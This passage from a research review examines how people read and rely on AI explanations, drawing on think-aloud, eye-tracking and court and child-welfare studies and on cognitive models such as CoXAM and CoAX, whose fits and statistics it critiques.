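The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but thought they came from a more intelligent robot. Their shortcut was to treat a visible calculation as evidence of better thinking. Many wrote that the numbers showed an algorithm or a mathematical method at work, although the other two robots also used one. One student saw no "signs of decision-making" in the robot that announced its actions, although it made the same decisions in the same way.

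Some of the online workers took their own confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence, while others associated numbers with precision. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the online workers and the study's other group both had unwarranted faith in numbers, but the evidence for the online workers is weaker. As a whole, the online workers ranked the numbers below the announcements on four dimensions and had no clear preference on intelligence, so those who admired the numbers must have been balanced by others who didn't.

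Both groups also found meanings that the designers had not intended. Ehsan and colleagues had included the announcements and the numbers as baselines with no explanatory content. But the workers valued the announcements because they could check that the robot did what it had said it would, and some took the robot's brevity as a sign of confidence. This check is reasonable, but a robot can pass it even when the move it announces takes it into the lava.

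Many students believed that the numbers would help them find faults later, even if they couldn't interpret them yet. A few worked out that the highest number marked the robot's next move, so they could have used the numbers to predict it. But the numbers didn't contain the information needed to find out why the robot had misjudged a move. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that similar faith in numbers may lead data scientists to trust SHAP too much, which would be a different shortcut from the satisficing that Kaur and colleagues proposed.

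AI training may not be the only reason the groups differed, since one consisted of students at a single university and the other of people paid to do small tasks online. Participants wrote their reasons after ranking the robots, so some of the reasons may be later justifications. They also didn't have to use the explanations to decide anything.

### Thinking aloud about the AI's advice

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while making decisions. Half judged from census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with an AI's prediction. For eight of these, they also saw a feature attribution computed with LIME. For the other eight, they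 saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in six of the 16.

Participants described three kinds of reasons for overriding the AI. Some had a strong view of the right answer. One knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others had views about how much each feature should count, for example that age should count for more than education. The third kind was a sign that the AI was unreliable, such as a wrong prediction for a similar person.

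People with only a weak opinion about the answer looked more closely at the explanation, and tended to follow the AI if they found nothing wrong with the explanation or couldn't understand it. This resembles one of the five strategies that Green and Chen's participants reported, relying on a score only when unsure. The people who most need an explanation to reveal the AI's errors may therefore be the least able to recognise them.

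Attributions also sometimes kept people from forming their own view. One participant said the coloured words in a biography encouraged a "scan the pink, scan the blue" approach. Bansal and colleagues' experiment similarly suggested that people skim highlighted text.

Participants also filled in missing meanings, as Jacovi and colleagues had predicted by imagining a reader. When a profile gave the occupation "engineer", several participants imagined a particular kind of engineer and judged the explanation accordingly. When the AI predicted "professor" and highlighted medical words, one participant decided that the person could be a medical professor and accepted both the explanation and the prediction. The AI had chosen only among five professions, so the participant had supplied the idea of a medical professor.

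The table shows how many answers participants got right when they worked alone and when they later saw the same cases with the AI's help. The figures are totals of the published counts for both tasks.

| Cases | Attribution: alone | Attribution: with AI | Similar cases: alone | Similar cases: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (130 for each explanation) | 95 | 114 | 88 | 114 |
| AI wrong (78 for each explanation) | 31 | 16 | 38 | 34 |
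| All (208 for each explanation) | 126 | 130 | 126 | 148 |

Participants gave 114 right answers with each type of explanation when the AI was right, so the similar cases had an advantage only when the AI was wrong. Chen and colleagues offer several reasons, including that similar cases disrupt people's own judgement less and help them learn about new features. For example, one participant noticed an organisation that also appeared in a similar biography, realised it was related to teaching, and changed the answer from psychologist to teacher.

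The counts suggest that participants relied mainly on one signal, whether the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. It had been in 23 of the 78 cases where the AI was wrong, and participants got 15 of these right alone and 20 with the AI. In the other 55, they went from 23 right answers alone to 14 with the AI, a drop similar to the one with attributions. Someone who followed the AI unless it had been wrong about both similar cases would have got at most 153 of the 208 cases right, or 74%, compared with the participants' 71%. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures could therefore mistake this shortcut for careful comparison of cases.

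The shortcut worked well here, because the AI was never wrong about both similar cases when it was right about the current one. It could also help in practice, because lenders already know which past borrowers defaulted. But the counts are small, and Chen and colleagues deliberately included many of the AI's errors, so the shortcut might be less reliable in ordinary use.

When shown attributions, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 18 cases. In eight, they said they had only a weak view of the answer. In six, they agreed with the explanation, and in the other four they followed the AI despite disagreeing with it. Some of the 18 original answers were probably lucky guesses, since people working alone were right only about 60% of the time, and someone who is guessing may well answer differently the second time.

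Chen and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud could have made participants pay more attention than they otherwise would have. Most participants also had experience with machine learning. Ordinary users in a hurry may rely on simpler shortcuts than these participants described.

### Where doctors look

Eye-tracking records fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, without asking people anything. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used it in a mock hospital ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommendation with four explanations, and chose again. The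 researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous.

Doctors said they would stop the AI from giving the dose automatically in 83% of the dangerous cases and 29% of the safe ones. (The paper's abstract gives 92% for the dangerous cases, but that includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the AI.) The doctors did much better than most online workers do when given wrong advice. However, the dangerous doses were extreme enough to recognise from the number alone, and more doctors might have missed subtler errors.

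A doctor can also reject the AI's dose and still move toward it. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved toward the AI's dose as a fraction of the initial gap, the same measure Rosbach and colleagues used with pathologists. That fraction did not differ significantly between safe and dangerous advice. Suppose a doctor first chooses a dose of 0.1 and the AI recommends 0.5. She would stop the AI from giving 0.5, but if she moves a quarter of the way toward it, she doubles her own dose to 0.2.

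In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when its advice was dangerous and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. Doctors fixated on the explanations 94 times with dangerous advice and 75 times with safe advice, which was not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that the explanations did not seem to protect doctors from bad advice. However, the eye-tracker worked for only 19 of the 38 doctors, which they say was too few to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. The increase of a quarter could therefore be real.

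The doctors' ratings did not match where they looked. They rated the explanation based on training examples 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Yet they looked at it more, relative to its size on the screen, than at any of the other three. Nagendran and colleagues take the mismatch as a reason not to rely on self-reports alone. It is also a reason not to rely on gaze alone, because people may look for a long time at something useless if it is hard to read.

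*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that used the terms and skin features dermatologists use. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with only an AI's prediction and then with the prediction and an explanation. Their accuracy, averaged over cancers and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The explanations always came second, so seeing each image again may account for some of the gain.

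The dermatologists' eyes made more stops, or fixations, when they disagreed with the AI. With explanations, they averaged 22.7 fixations per case when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. Disagreement may have prompted them to look harder, or looking harder may have led them to disagree. Chanda and colleagues point out that eye-tracking can't show why a person looked at something.

An experiment that varies the explanation gives better evidence of its effect. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. An AI gave advice, which was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card describing which part of the X-ray to check and what signs to look for.

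When the advice was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for people without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account if the card made checking easier, and it suggests that the maze result can carry over to a medical task.

But more looking did not clearly lead to better answers. People with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice and people without it rejected 51.2%, a difference of nine judgements out of 168 in each group. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. Han and colleagues don't claim an improvement in diagnosis, and they note that extra looking can also be a sign of uncertainty. They judged correctness by the labels in a public collection of X-rays, not by an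 independent diagnosis of each patient.

Averages can also hide large differences between professionals. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, a 2025 study of three radiologists, one followed the AI in 95% of chest X-rays, while the others did so in 71% and 77%. When the AI had missed something, the first radiologist followed it in 75% of cases and the others in 33% and 42%.

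### What clinicians ask for

People who work with a system for months may want different explanations from the ones its designers expect. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) follows a team that built an AI to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The developers first gave clinicians the predictions without explanations, to find out what they would ask. The clinicians wanted to compare the AI's conclusion with their own, whereas the developers had assumed they would want technical accounts of how the AI worked.

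The developers had also watched clinicians disagree about one infant. They thought that if the AI marked the video clips that suggested a higher risk, clinicians could watch those clips again and decide whether they agreed. Like the card in Han and colleagues' experiment, the marks would send clinicians back to the evidence, but the marks might also anchor clinicians on the clips the AI had chosen.

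Clinicians' statements about AI do not always match how they use it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians could express scepticism about an AI's advice but still rely on it. Green and Chen found a similar gap between what people said about risk and how they made decisions.

### Judges and child-welfare screeners

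Courts and child-welfare agencies have used risk scores for years, and their records cover far more decisions than any laboratory study. But these systems mostly showed officials a score or risk category without explaining it. The records therefore contain evidence about when professionals follow a score, but almost none about how they would interpret an explanation.

In 2011, Kentucky made a risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions, though judges could still override its recommendation. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases from the state. The law changed how judges set bail, but it led to only a small increase in releases, and the changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. A half-hour experiment can't detect this kind of fading, because participants who rely heavily on a score in their first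 40 cases might ignore it after a year.

In an earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with a similar risk score. This agrees with Green and Chen's finding that scores had more influence when they counted against Black defendants. But the court records are weaker evidence of causation, because judges know things about a defendant that the score leaves out, and different judges hear different cases.

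Virginia's judges received risk scores when sentencing people for certain non-violent crimes. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were often lenient with young defendants, whose scores were high largely because young people reoffend more often.

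Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less to blame, so a judge could fully understand and believe the score and still depart from it. A researcher who measured those decisions only against reoffending would count many of them as mistakes. In the laboratory tasks, accuracy was usually the only goal, so departing from a correct prediction was an error by definition.

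The clearest evidence that professionals can detect wrong scores comes from a technical fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there used a score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and the fault caused the system to calculate some scores from incorrect inputs. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

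That seems to clash with Green and Chen's experiments, in which people rarely relied more on the model when it was more accurate. A likely reason is that the hotline staff had the caller's account of what had happened, while participants in the loan task knew nothing about a borrower that the model didn't. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study also had extra information and still followed many of the AI's errors, but they were new to the task.

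Experience may matter as much as information. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and Chouldechova in which less experienced child-welfare workers kept closer to the risk scores, while senior workers did more of their own screening. Senior workers may be better at noticing a wrong score, or they may trust all scores less. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether senior workers also override correct scores more often.

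## Computer models of how a person reads an explanation

What people say and where they look only hint at the shortcuts they use. Researchers can also write a proposed shortcut as a computer program, have it answer the same questions as the participants, and compare the answers. This forces researchers to be exact, because the program has to predict how many people will misread a particular picture. Jacovi and colleagues predicted in words which format leads to which misreading. Rastogi and colleagues' formula gives numbers, but they don't describe how a person interprets an explanation.

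### Readers who expect the AI to see what they see

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto model a person who sees a photograph with a saliency map and predicts how an AI labelled the photograph. This person starts from the label she would choose herself, because people who know nothing about someone else's beliefs tend to assume those beliefs are like their own. She then imagines which regions she would highlight to justify each possible label, and shifts her prediction toward the label whose imagined map looks more like the AI's.

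Bayes' rule expresses this as

P(*c* | *e*, *x*) = p(*e* | *c*, *x*) P(*c* | *x*) / Σ p(*e* | *c*′, *x*) P(*c*′ | *x*)

where *x* is the photograph, *e* is the AI's map, *c* is a label and the sum runs over all the possible labels *c*′. P(*c* | *x*) is what she expects before she sees the map. The other term, p(*e* | *c*, *x*), is how likely she would be to give this map as her own explanation for the label:

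p(*e* | *c*, *x*) = *λ* exp[−*λ*(1 − *s*)]

Here *s* is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the AI's map and the one she would have drawn for *c*. The number *λ* sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike, and is the only number the researchers adjust to fit people's answers.

The exponential comes from Shepard's law of generalisation. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard showed that the chance of applying what one has learned about one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two seem more different. If *λ* is 5, every drop of 0.2 in similarity cuts the likelihood by about 63%.

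Suppose a photograph shows a toaster next to a thin, bright reflection, and the AI labelled it either "toaster" or "quill". Without a map, the reader gives "toaster" a 70% chance. She would highlight only the toaster to explain "toaster" and only the reflection to explain "quill". The AI's map has a brightness of 0.75 on the toaster, 1 on the reflection and 0 on the background. Yang and colleagues use cosine similarity, which multiplies two maps region by region, adds up the results and divides by the length of each map. The AI's map has a length of √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25, so its similarity is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6 to her toaster map and 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 to her quill map. With a *λ* of 5, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(5 × (0.8 − 0.6)), or about 2.7, which raises her probability for "quill" from 30% to 54%.

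Only the difference between the two similarities matters. A map that highlights only the background has a similarity of 0 to both of her maps, so it leaves her at 70% for "toaster". Such a map might make a real person suspect that the AI had gone wrong somewhere and trust its label less, but this model doesn't allow for that.

### Eighty-nine photographs

Yang and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and models before collecting the data. Participants predicted how an image-recognition network had labelled each of 89 photographs, choosing between the right label and a wrong one. The network had mislabelled 59 of them. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and the model used their average answers as its starting predictions. Another 46 saw the photographs with saliency maps. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew the regions that mattered for each label, and the averages of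 these drawings served as the maps a reader would imagine.

Without maps, participants expected the network to give the right label in 73% of trials, although it had done so for only 34% of the photographs. They predicted its label correctly 86% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. With maps, they did so 83% of the time when it was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. The maps therefore helped people anticipate errors, but their accuracy when the network was wrong remained below 50%.

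The model reproduced this pattern without any information about which labels were wrong. Its predictions across the photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers, where 1 would mean that both ranked the photographs in the same order. This figure probably overstates how well the model describes how people read maps, because the model uses people's answers without maps, and a photograph that misleads people without a map will often mislead them with one. Yang and colleagues did not preregister this correlation, and they don't report it for the rival models.

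They did compare the models' squared errors, predicting each photograph after fitting the model to the other 88:

| Rival model | What it changes | Extra error compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | Ignores the map | 0.014 |
| Pixel distance | Adds up the differences between pixels instead of measuring overlap | 0.005 |
| Symmetric curve | Treats very similar and very dissimilar maps alike | 0.015 |

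The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the size of the improvement. The prior-only model predicts that maps change nothing, so its error equals the change they caused. That change averaged 8 percentage points with a standard deviation of 17, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.08² + 0.17² = 0.035. The full model removes around 40% of this squared error, which is respectable for a model with one adjustable number, and its typical error is about 15 points instead of 19.

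The alternative models were not very strong, though. The symmetric curve gives the same result for a map identical to the reader's own as for one that has nothing in common with it. Hardly anyone would propose that as a theory, and it did no better than ignoring the map. Pixel distance is a more serious alternative, and it came fairly close.

A more interesting rival to the model would be a reader who looks only at the brightest region. In the toaster example, the model's 54% could mean that everyone leans slightly toward "quill". The average would also be 54% if about a third of readers went by the brightest region and the others ignored the map. Yang and colleagues fitted the model to averages across participants, so they can't tell these possibilities apart.

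It is also unclear whether participants projected their own beliefs onto the network or expected it to be accurate. When people find a photograph easy, either assumption leads them to predict that the network will choose the right label. Researchers could separate the two by showing participants the right labels for photographs they had mislabeled. Participants who expect the network to be accurate would predict the revealed label, while those who project their own perception would expect the network to have mislabeled the photograph too.

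The drawings are another weak point. For the right label, the researchers only told people to enclose the object, while for the wrong one they asked which regions "the robot" had attended to. The drawings for the right label are therefore more outlines than explanations. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the right label, because their drawings differed too much from the consensus.

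### A reader with several strategies

The reader in that model always uses the same strategy. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) presents CoXAM, a model that switches between strategies depending on how well they work and how long they take. It covers two ways of explaining an AI's overall behaviour, weights and rules. A weights explanation gives each input a factor, which the reader multiplies by the input's value before adding up the results. A rules explanation is a small decision tree.

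The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud during two tasks. One was forward simulation, and the other was counterfactual simulation, in which a person changes one input to make the AI give a different output. They identified seven strategies:

| Task | Explanation | Strategy | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Approximate calculation | Multiplies and adds, roughly |
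| Forward | Weights | Feature attribution | Goes by a vague sense of how each input pushes the result |
| Forward | Rules | Tree traversal | Follows the branches to the end |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Inverse calculation | Works out how far an input has to move |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Inverse feature attribution | Judges by feel how far it has to move |
| Counterfactual | Rules | Threshold crossing | Moves an input past a cut-off in the tree |
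| Counterfactual | Either | Availability heuristic | Repeats an earlier change |

One student used inverse calculation to work out how to turn a total of 290 negative. He divided 290 by 90, the factor for a mushroom's height, got a little over 3 and considered lowering the height by 4. He also reported that he "did the same change of Sulphates as last time", an example of the "availability heuristic". Here the term means reusing an answer that comes to mind easily, but psychologists normally use it for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

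CoXAM's memory follows ACT-R, an established theory of how people store and recall facts. It stores each factor, cut-off and branch as a separate item with an activation of

*A* = ln(Σ 1/√*t*ⱼ) − *m* + noise

where *t*ⱼ is the time since the reader used the item for the *j*-th time, and *m* is the number of ways in which the item differs from what she is trying to recall. She recalls the item with the highest activation, provided it is above a threshold. If time is in seconds and there is no noise, a matching number that she read once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln 0.1 = −2.3. If she read it twice at about that time, the activation is ln 0.2 = −1.6. With a threshold of −2, she remembers it only if she read it twice.

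On this account, trees are harder to remember than weights. To follow a tree through two levels from memory, a reader has to recall seven items: an input, a cut-off and a branch at each level, and then the final label. If she has a 95% chance of recalling each item, she has a 70% chance of recalling all seven. With weights for three factors, her chance of recalling them all is 86%, and if she forgets one she can still add up the other two.

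### From evidence to an answer

For forward simulation, CoXAM turns evidence into an answer with a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s to describe choices between two options. Evidence builds up with random fluctuations until the total reaches one of two boundaries, and the person gives the matching answer. When the evidence is strong, the total drifts faster toward the correct boundary. If the boundaries are further apart, the person takes longer but makes fewer mistakes.

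In CoXAM, the probability of choosing the answer that the evidence supports, and the average time this takes, are

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*ae* / *n*²))

time = (*a* / *e*) tanh(*ae* / *n*²)

where *a* is effort (the distance to the boundaries), *e* is the strength of the evidence and *n* is noise. For weights, *e* is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of the separate contributions. It is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they nearly cancel out. The table applies this to the contributions of the three loan applicants from the start of the report, with *n* set to 1 and time in arbitrary units:

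| Contributions in points | Evidence | With an effort of 1 | With an effort of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12, +8, −5 | 15/25 = 0.60 | 77% right, time 0.9 | 92% right, time 2.8 |
| +20, −5, −5 | 10/30 = 0.33 | 66% right, time 1.0 | 79% right, time 3.5 |
| −12, +5, +5, +5 | 3/27 = 0.11 | 56% right, time 1.0 | 61% right, time 3.9 |

CoXAM adds one second to a strategy's time for each number the person reads and two for each explicit calculation. It rates the strategy by its chance of matching the AI's output minus *γ* times that time, where *γ* is how much the person minds spending time. A small neural network, which the researchers first trained on four other datasets, learns by trial and error which strategy and how much effort give the best rating. Resource-rational anchoring involves the same trade-off between accuracy and time.

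In the table, doubling the effort gains 15 points when the contributions clearly point one way but only 5 when they nearly cancel, even though it adds more time in the second case. A person who follows this rule should therefore think hard about clear cases and more or less guess the close ones. The students who read bar charts for Rawshan and colleagues seem to have done the opposite, since they looked at more bars in close cases, although looking at more bars isn't quite the same as deliberating longer.

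The standard drift-diffusion model also can't represent how people improve with practice, as *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) points out. CoXAM handles this outside the drift-diffusion part, by updating the reader's vague sense of the factors each time she finds out what the AI predicted.

### How well does CoXAM fit?

Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested CoXAM on 340 online participants, after using comprehension questions to exclude another 300. Each participant made 40 predictions and then 40 counterfactual changes for an AI that classified either wines or mushrooms from six inputs. Some participants saw explanations in the form of weights, some saw rules and some saw a mixture. The researchers hid the explanation in some of the trials.

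People who saw rules as a decision tree predicted the AI's output correctly in 79% of mushroom cases and 75% of wine cases when the tree was visible, but in only 64% of each from memory. For people who saw weights, hiding them made no significant difference to accuracy. These results agree with CoXAM's account of memory, although the weights result could also mean that people made little use of the weights when they could see them.

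The researchers fitted three numbers to each person's 40 predictions: her noise, her memory threshold and her *γ*. They compared models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for giving low probabilities to people's actual answers and for each number fitted, so a lower score is better. One rival model gives the answer that the explanation implies, with some random errors. Another, nearest neighbours, ignores the explanation and copies the AI's output from the most similar earlier cases. The last column shows the score for a coin toss, which was not part of the comparison but is easy to calculate because it has no numbers to fit.

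| Condition | CoXAM | Follow the explanation | Nearest neighbours | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, rules | 48.8 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 55.5 |
| Wine, weights | 50.9 | 59.7 | 67.6 | 55.5 |
| Mushrooms, rules | 52.5 | 47.1 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Mushrooms, weights | 54.1 | 77.7 | 63.6 | 55.5 |

CoXAM does best in three of these four conditions and in both conditions with a mixture of explanations. But most of the other models do worse than a coin toss, and CoXAM beats it by only 1 to 7 points. It typically assigns a probability of about 60% to the answer that a person chose.

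The averages look much better. Across twelve conditions, the accuracy of the participants Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated with CoXAM correlated at 0.91 with that of real people and was typically off by less than 2 percentage points. However, the simulation used parameters fitted to those same people, and a model can reproduce how many mistakes people make without predicting which ones.

In the main rival model for the counterfactual task, people choose inputs in proportion to their importance to the AI, as measured by SHAP. CoXAM has the better published score in all six conditions, but those scores don't include a penalty for its three fitted parameters. With the penalty used in the forward task, about 11 points, the SHAP model would score better in four of the six. That penalty may be too large, because one of the three parameters is how far people overshoot a cut-off, which probably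 doesn't affect which input they choose. With a penalty for two parameters, CoXAM scores better in all six conditions, but mostly by less than 2 points.

CoXAM estimates that people who saw rules used the availability heuristic in about 43% of counterfactual trials. In the simulations, the heuristic succeeded only 21% to 33% of the time. The 43% comes from a fitted model rather than direct observation. Someone who keeps lowering sulphates may be repeating her last answer, or she may remember that sulphates have a cut-off near the bottom of the tree and be trying to cross it. The two strategies would often lead to nearly the same change.

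Bin Rawshan and colleagues also use the model to explain why readers do better with one strategy than another. On the wine data, simulated readers got 73% right when they went by a vague sense of the factors and 48% when they calculated. The researchers attribute this to the data's larger numbers, which make mental arithmetic harder. That may well be true of people, but the published formulas can't show it. The evidence is a ratio, so multiplying every factor by ten doesn't change it, and every calculation takes two seconds however big the numbers are.

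### The same approach with bar charts

In April 2026 the same team, Rawshan and colleagues, published a similar model, CoAX, for feature attribution and feature importance charts. It relies mainly on memory of earlier cases rather than on factors and branches. The reader compares a new case with those she recalls, and the weight of each recalled case falls exponentially as its difference from the new one grows, as in Shepard's law. If she recalls two cases the AI labelled "high income", with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, and one labelled "low income", with a similarity of 0.4, she predicts "high" with a probability of 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%.

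The strategies differ in what the reader compares. She might ignore the chart and look at the same few inputs every time, look at the inputs with the highest scores in this case, or look only at the scores. She might also add up the scores, recalling their direction from memory if the chart doesn't show it.

The team fitted the model to 335 online participants, who predicted an AI's labels for wines, forests or people's incomes. For each session of 18 test answers, they selected the strategy with the best BIC. Across the three datasets, people with an importance chart on the screen divided as follows:

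| Strategy | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Add up the scores | 37–39% |
| Use the same few inputs and ignore the chart | 22–35% |
| Compare the inputs with the highest scores | 18–37% |
| Go by the scores alone | 3–7% |

These shares exclude the 14% of participants whose answers looked most like guessing. If the estimates are roughly right, people ignored the chart in more than a fifth of the remaining sessions.

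When people saw attribution charts, the fitting procedure matched all of them to adding up the scores, as expected, because the earlier think-aloud study had found no other strategy for this format. The procedure also estimated how many bars each person added up, with one meaning that they looked only at the largest. For people matched to this strategy, with either kind of chart, the fitted number averaged 3.75 out of a permitted maximum of 4, so most seem to have used more than the largest bar. But the published standard deviation of 1.07 is impossible for numbers between 1 and 4 with that average, so the figure needs checking.

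CoAX typically gave a probability of 73% to the answers that people with attribution charts chose, compared with 65% for a small neural network that the researchers trained on the same cases. But on BIC, where lower is better, the neural network (21.3) and nearest neighbours (22.3) both beat CoAX (25.7), although the published table marks CoAX as the best. Random guessing would score about 25. Eighteen answers per person are probably too few to fit a strategy and several numbers to each person.

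### Other recent models

*CoAX* cites CUE, another model from 2025, which relates people's understanding of an explanation to how legible and readable it is. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) offers a theory that people can predict even a computationally complex algorithm if they can form and hold a mental model of it with little effort. This fits the finding that people remembered weights better than trees.

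Several other models concern whether people follow an AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates a person's general tendency to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. *A race to belief* (2025) uses a drift-diffusion model to study whether students trust an AI or a human informant. In that model, a student who favours the AI from the outset starts closer to the AI's decision boundary, while one who finds its information more convincing drifts toward that boundary faster. An explanation could affect any of these quantities, but none of them describes how the person understood it.

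### Would another shortcut fit just as well?

A good fit for one strategy doesn't rule out others that lead to the same answers. Suppose two strategies disagree on only 3 of a person's 18 cases, and she follows her own strategy 80% of the time. In about 10% of such sessions, at least two of those three answers will match the wrong strategy. If the strategies disagree on only one case, the error rate is 20%, and it increases when there are more strategies to choose from.

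Researchers can measure this problem by simulating readers whose strategy they know and checking how often the fitting procedure identifies it. The CoXAM and CoAX papers don't report such a check. Researchers could also pick test cases on which the strategies disagree. For CoXAM, the researchers instead picked cases so that the AI gave each label half the time and the explanation agreed with the AI in 90% of cases.

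Response times would help too. In the drift-diffusion formulas, doubling both *a* and *n*² doubles the time but leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. A careful reader with noisy thinking can therefore give the same answers as a hasty reader with clear thinking, and only their response times would distinguish them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the forward task to people's answers alone and aimed only for rough timings, so they gave up one of the main advantages of drift-diffusion.

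People may also use a shortcut because someone has told them to. The CoXAM study's tutorial on weights mentioned a "possible shortcut" of focusing on the inputs that usually contribute most, so participants who did this may not have thought of it themselves.

### New people, new tasks and written explanations

A model of how people think should work for people and tasks it wasn't fitted to. Yang and colleagues partly tested this by predicting the answers for each photograph from the answers for the others, but all the answers came from the same participants. To apply their model to a new photograph, they would need one group to predict the AI's label without a map and two more groups to draw regions. It might be easier to show people the map and ask them. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest generating the drawings automatically.

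CoXAM was well suited to such a test because the same people did both tasks. A person's memory and dislike of wasting time shouldn't change much within an hour, so the parameters fitted to their predictions should help predict their counterfactual changes. Instead, the researchers refitted the parameters for the second task.

For CoAX, Rawshan and colleagues used one set of parameter distributions for all three datasets, which is a harder test. On the income and forest datasets, the model's ranking of the strategies was much the same as the ranking from people's results. On the wine dataset, the model predicted that people who had trained with importance charts and added up the scores from memory would be among the most accurate, but that group was one of the weaker ones.

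The team also used CoAX to predict the results of experiments they hadn't run. One prediction is that giving people more inputs makes them worse at predicting the AI's output without an explanation, but better with an attribution chart. An experiment with real people could easily disprove this, so it would test CoAX better than fitting more existing data.

Both CoXAM and CoAX leave out what people already believe. In the CoXAM study, participants sorted mushrooms into "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of edible and poisonous, so that their knowledge of mushrooms wouldn't influence them. That makes it easier to see how they use an explanation, but it removes what Yang and colleagues consider most important. A loan officer knows what "default" means and has opinions about who is likely to default. If half the participants saw the real labels, researchers could find out how often people follow such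 opinions instead of the chart.

The explanations in these experiments were also simple, with five or six inputs or a tree of at most three levels, whereas chatbots explain themselves in paragraphs. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that a language model could convert such text into inputs and rules for CoXAM. This might work for readers who try to extract the same information. But if people accept an explanation because it sounds fluent or confident, the conversion would remove the wording that persuaded them, and CoXAM could not predict their mistake.
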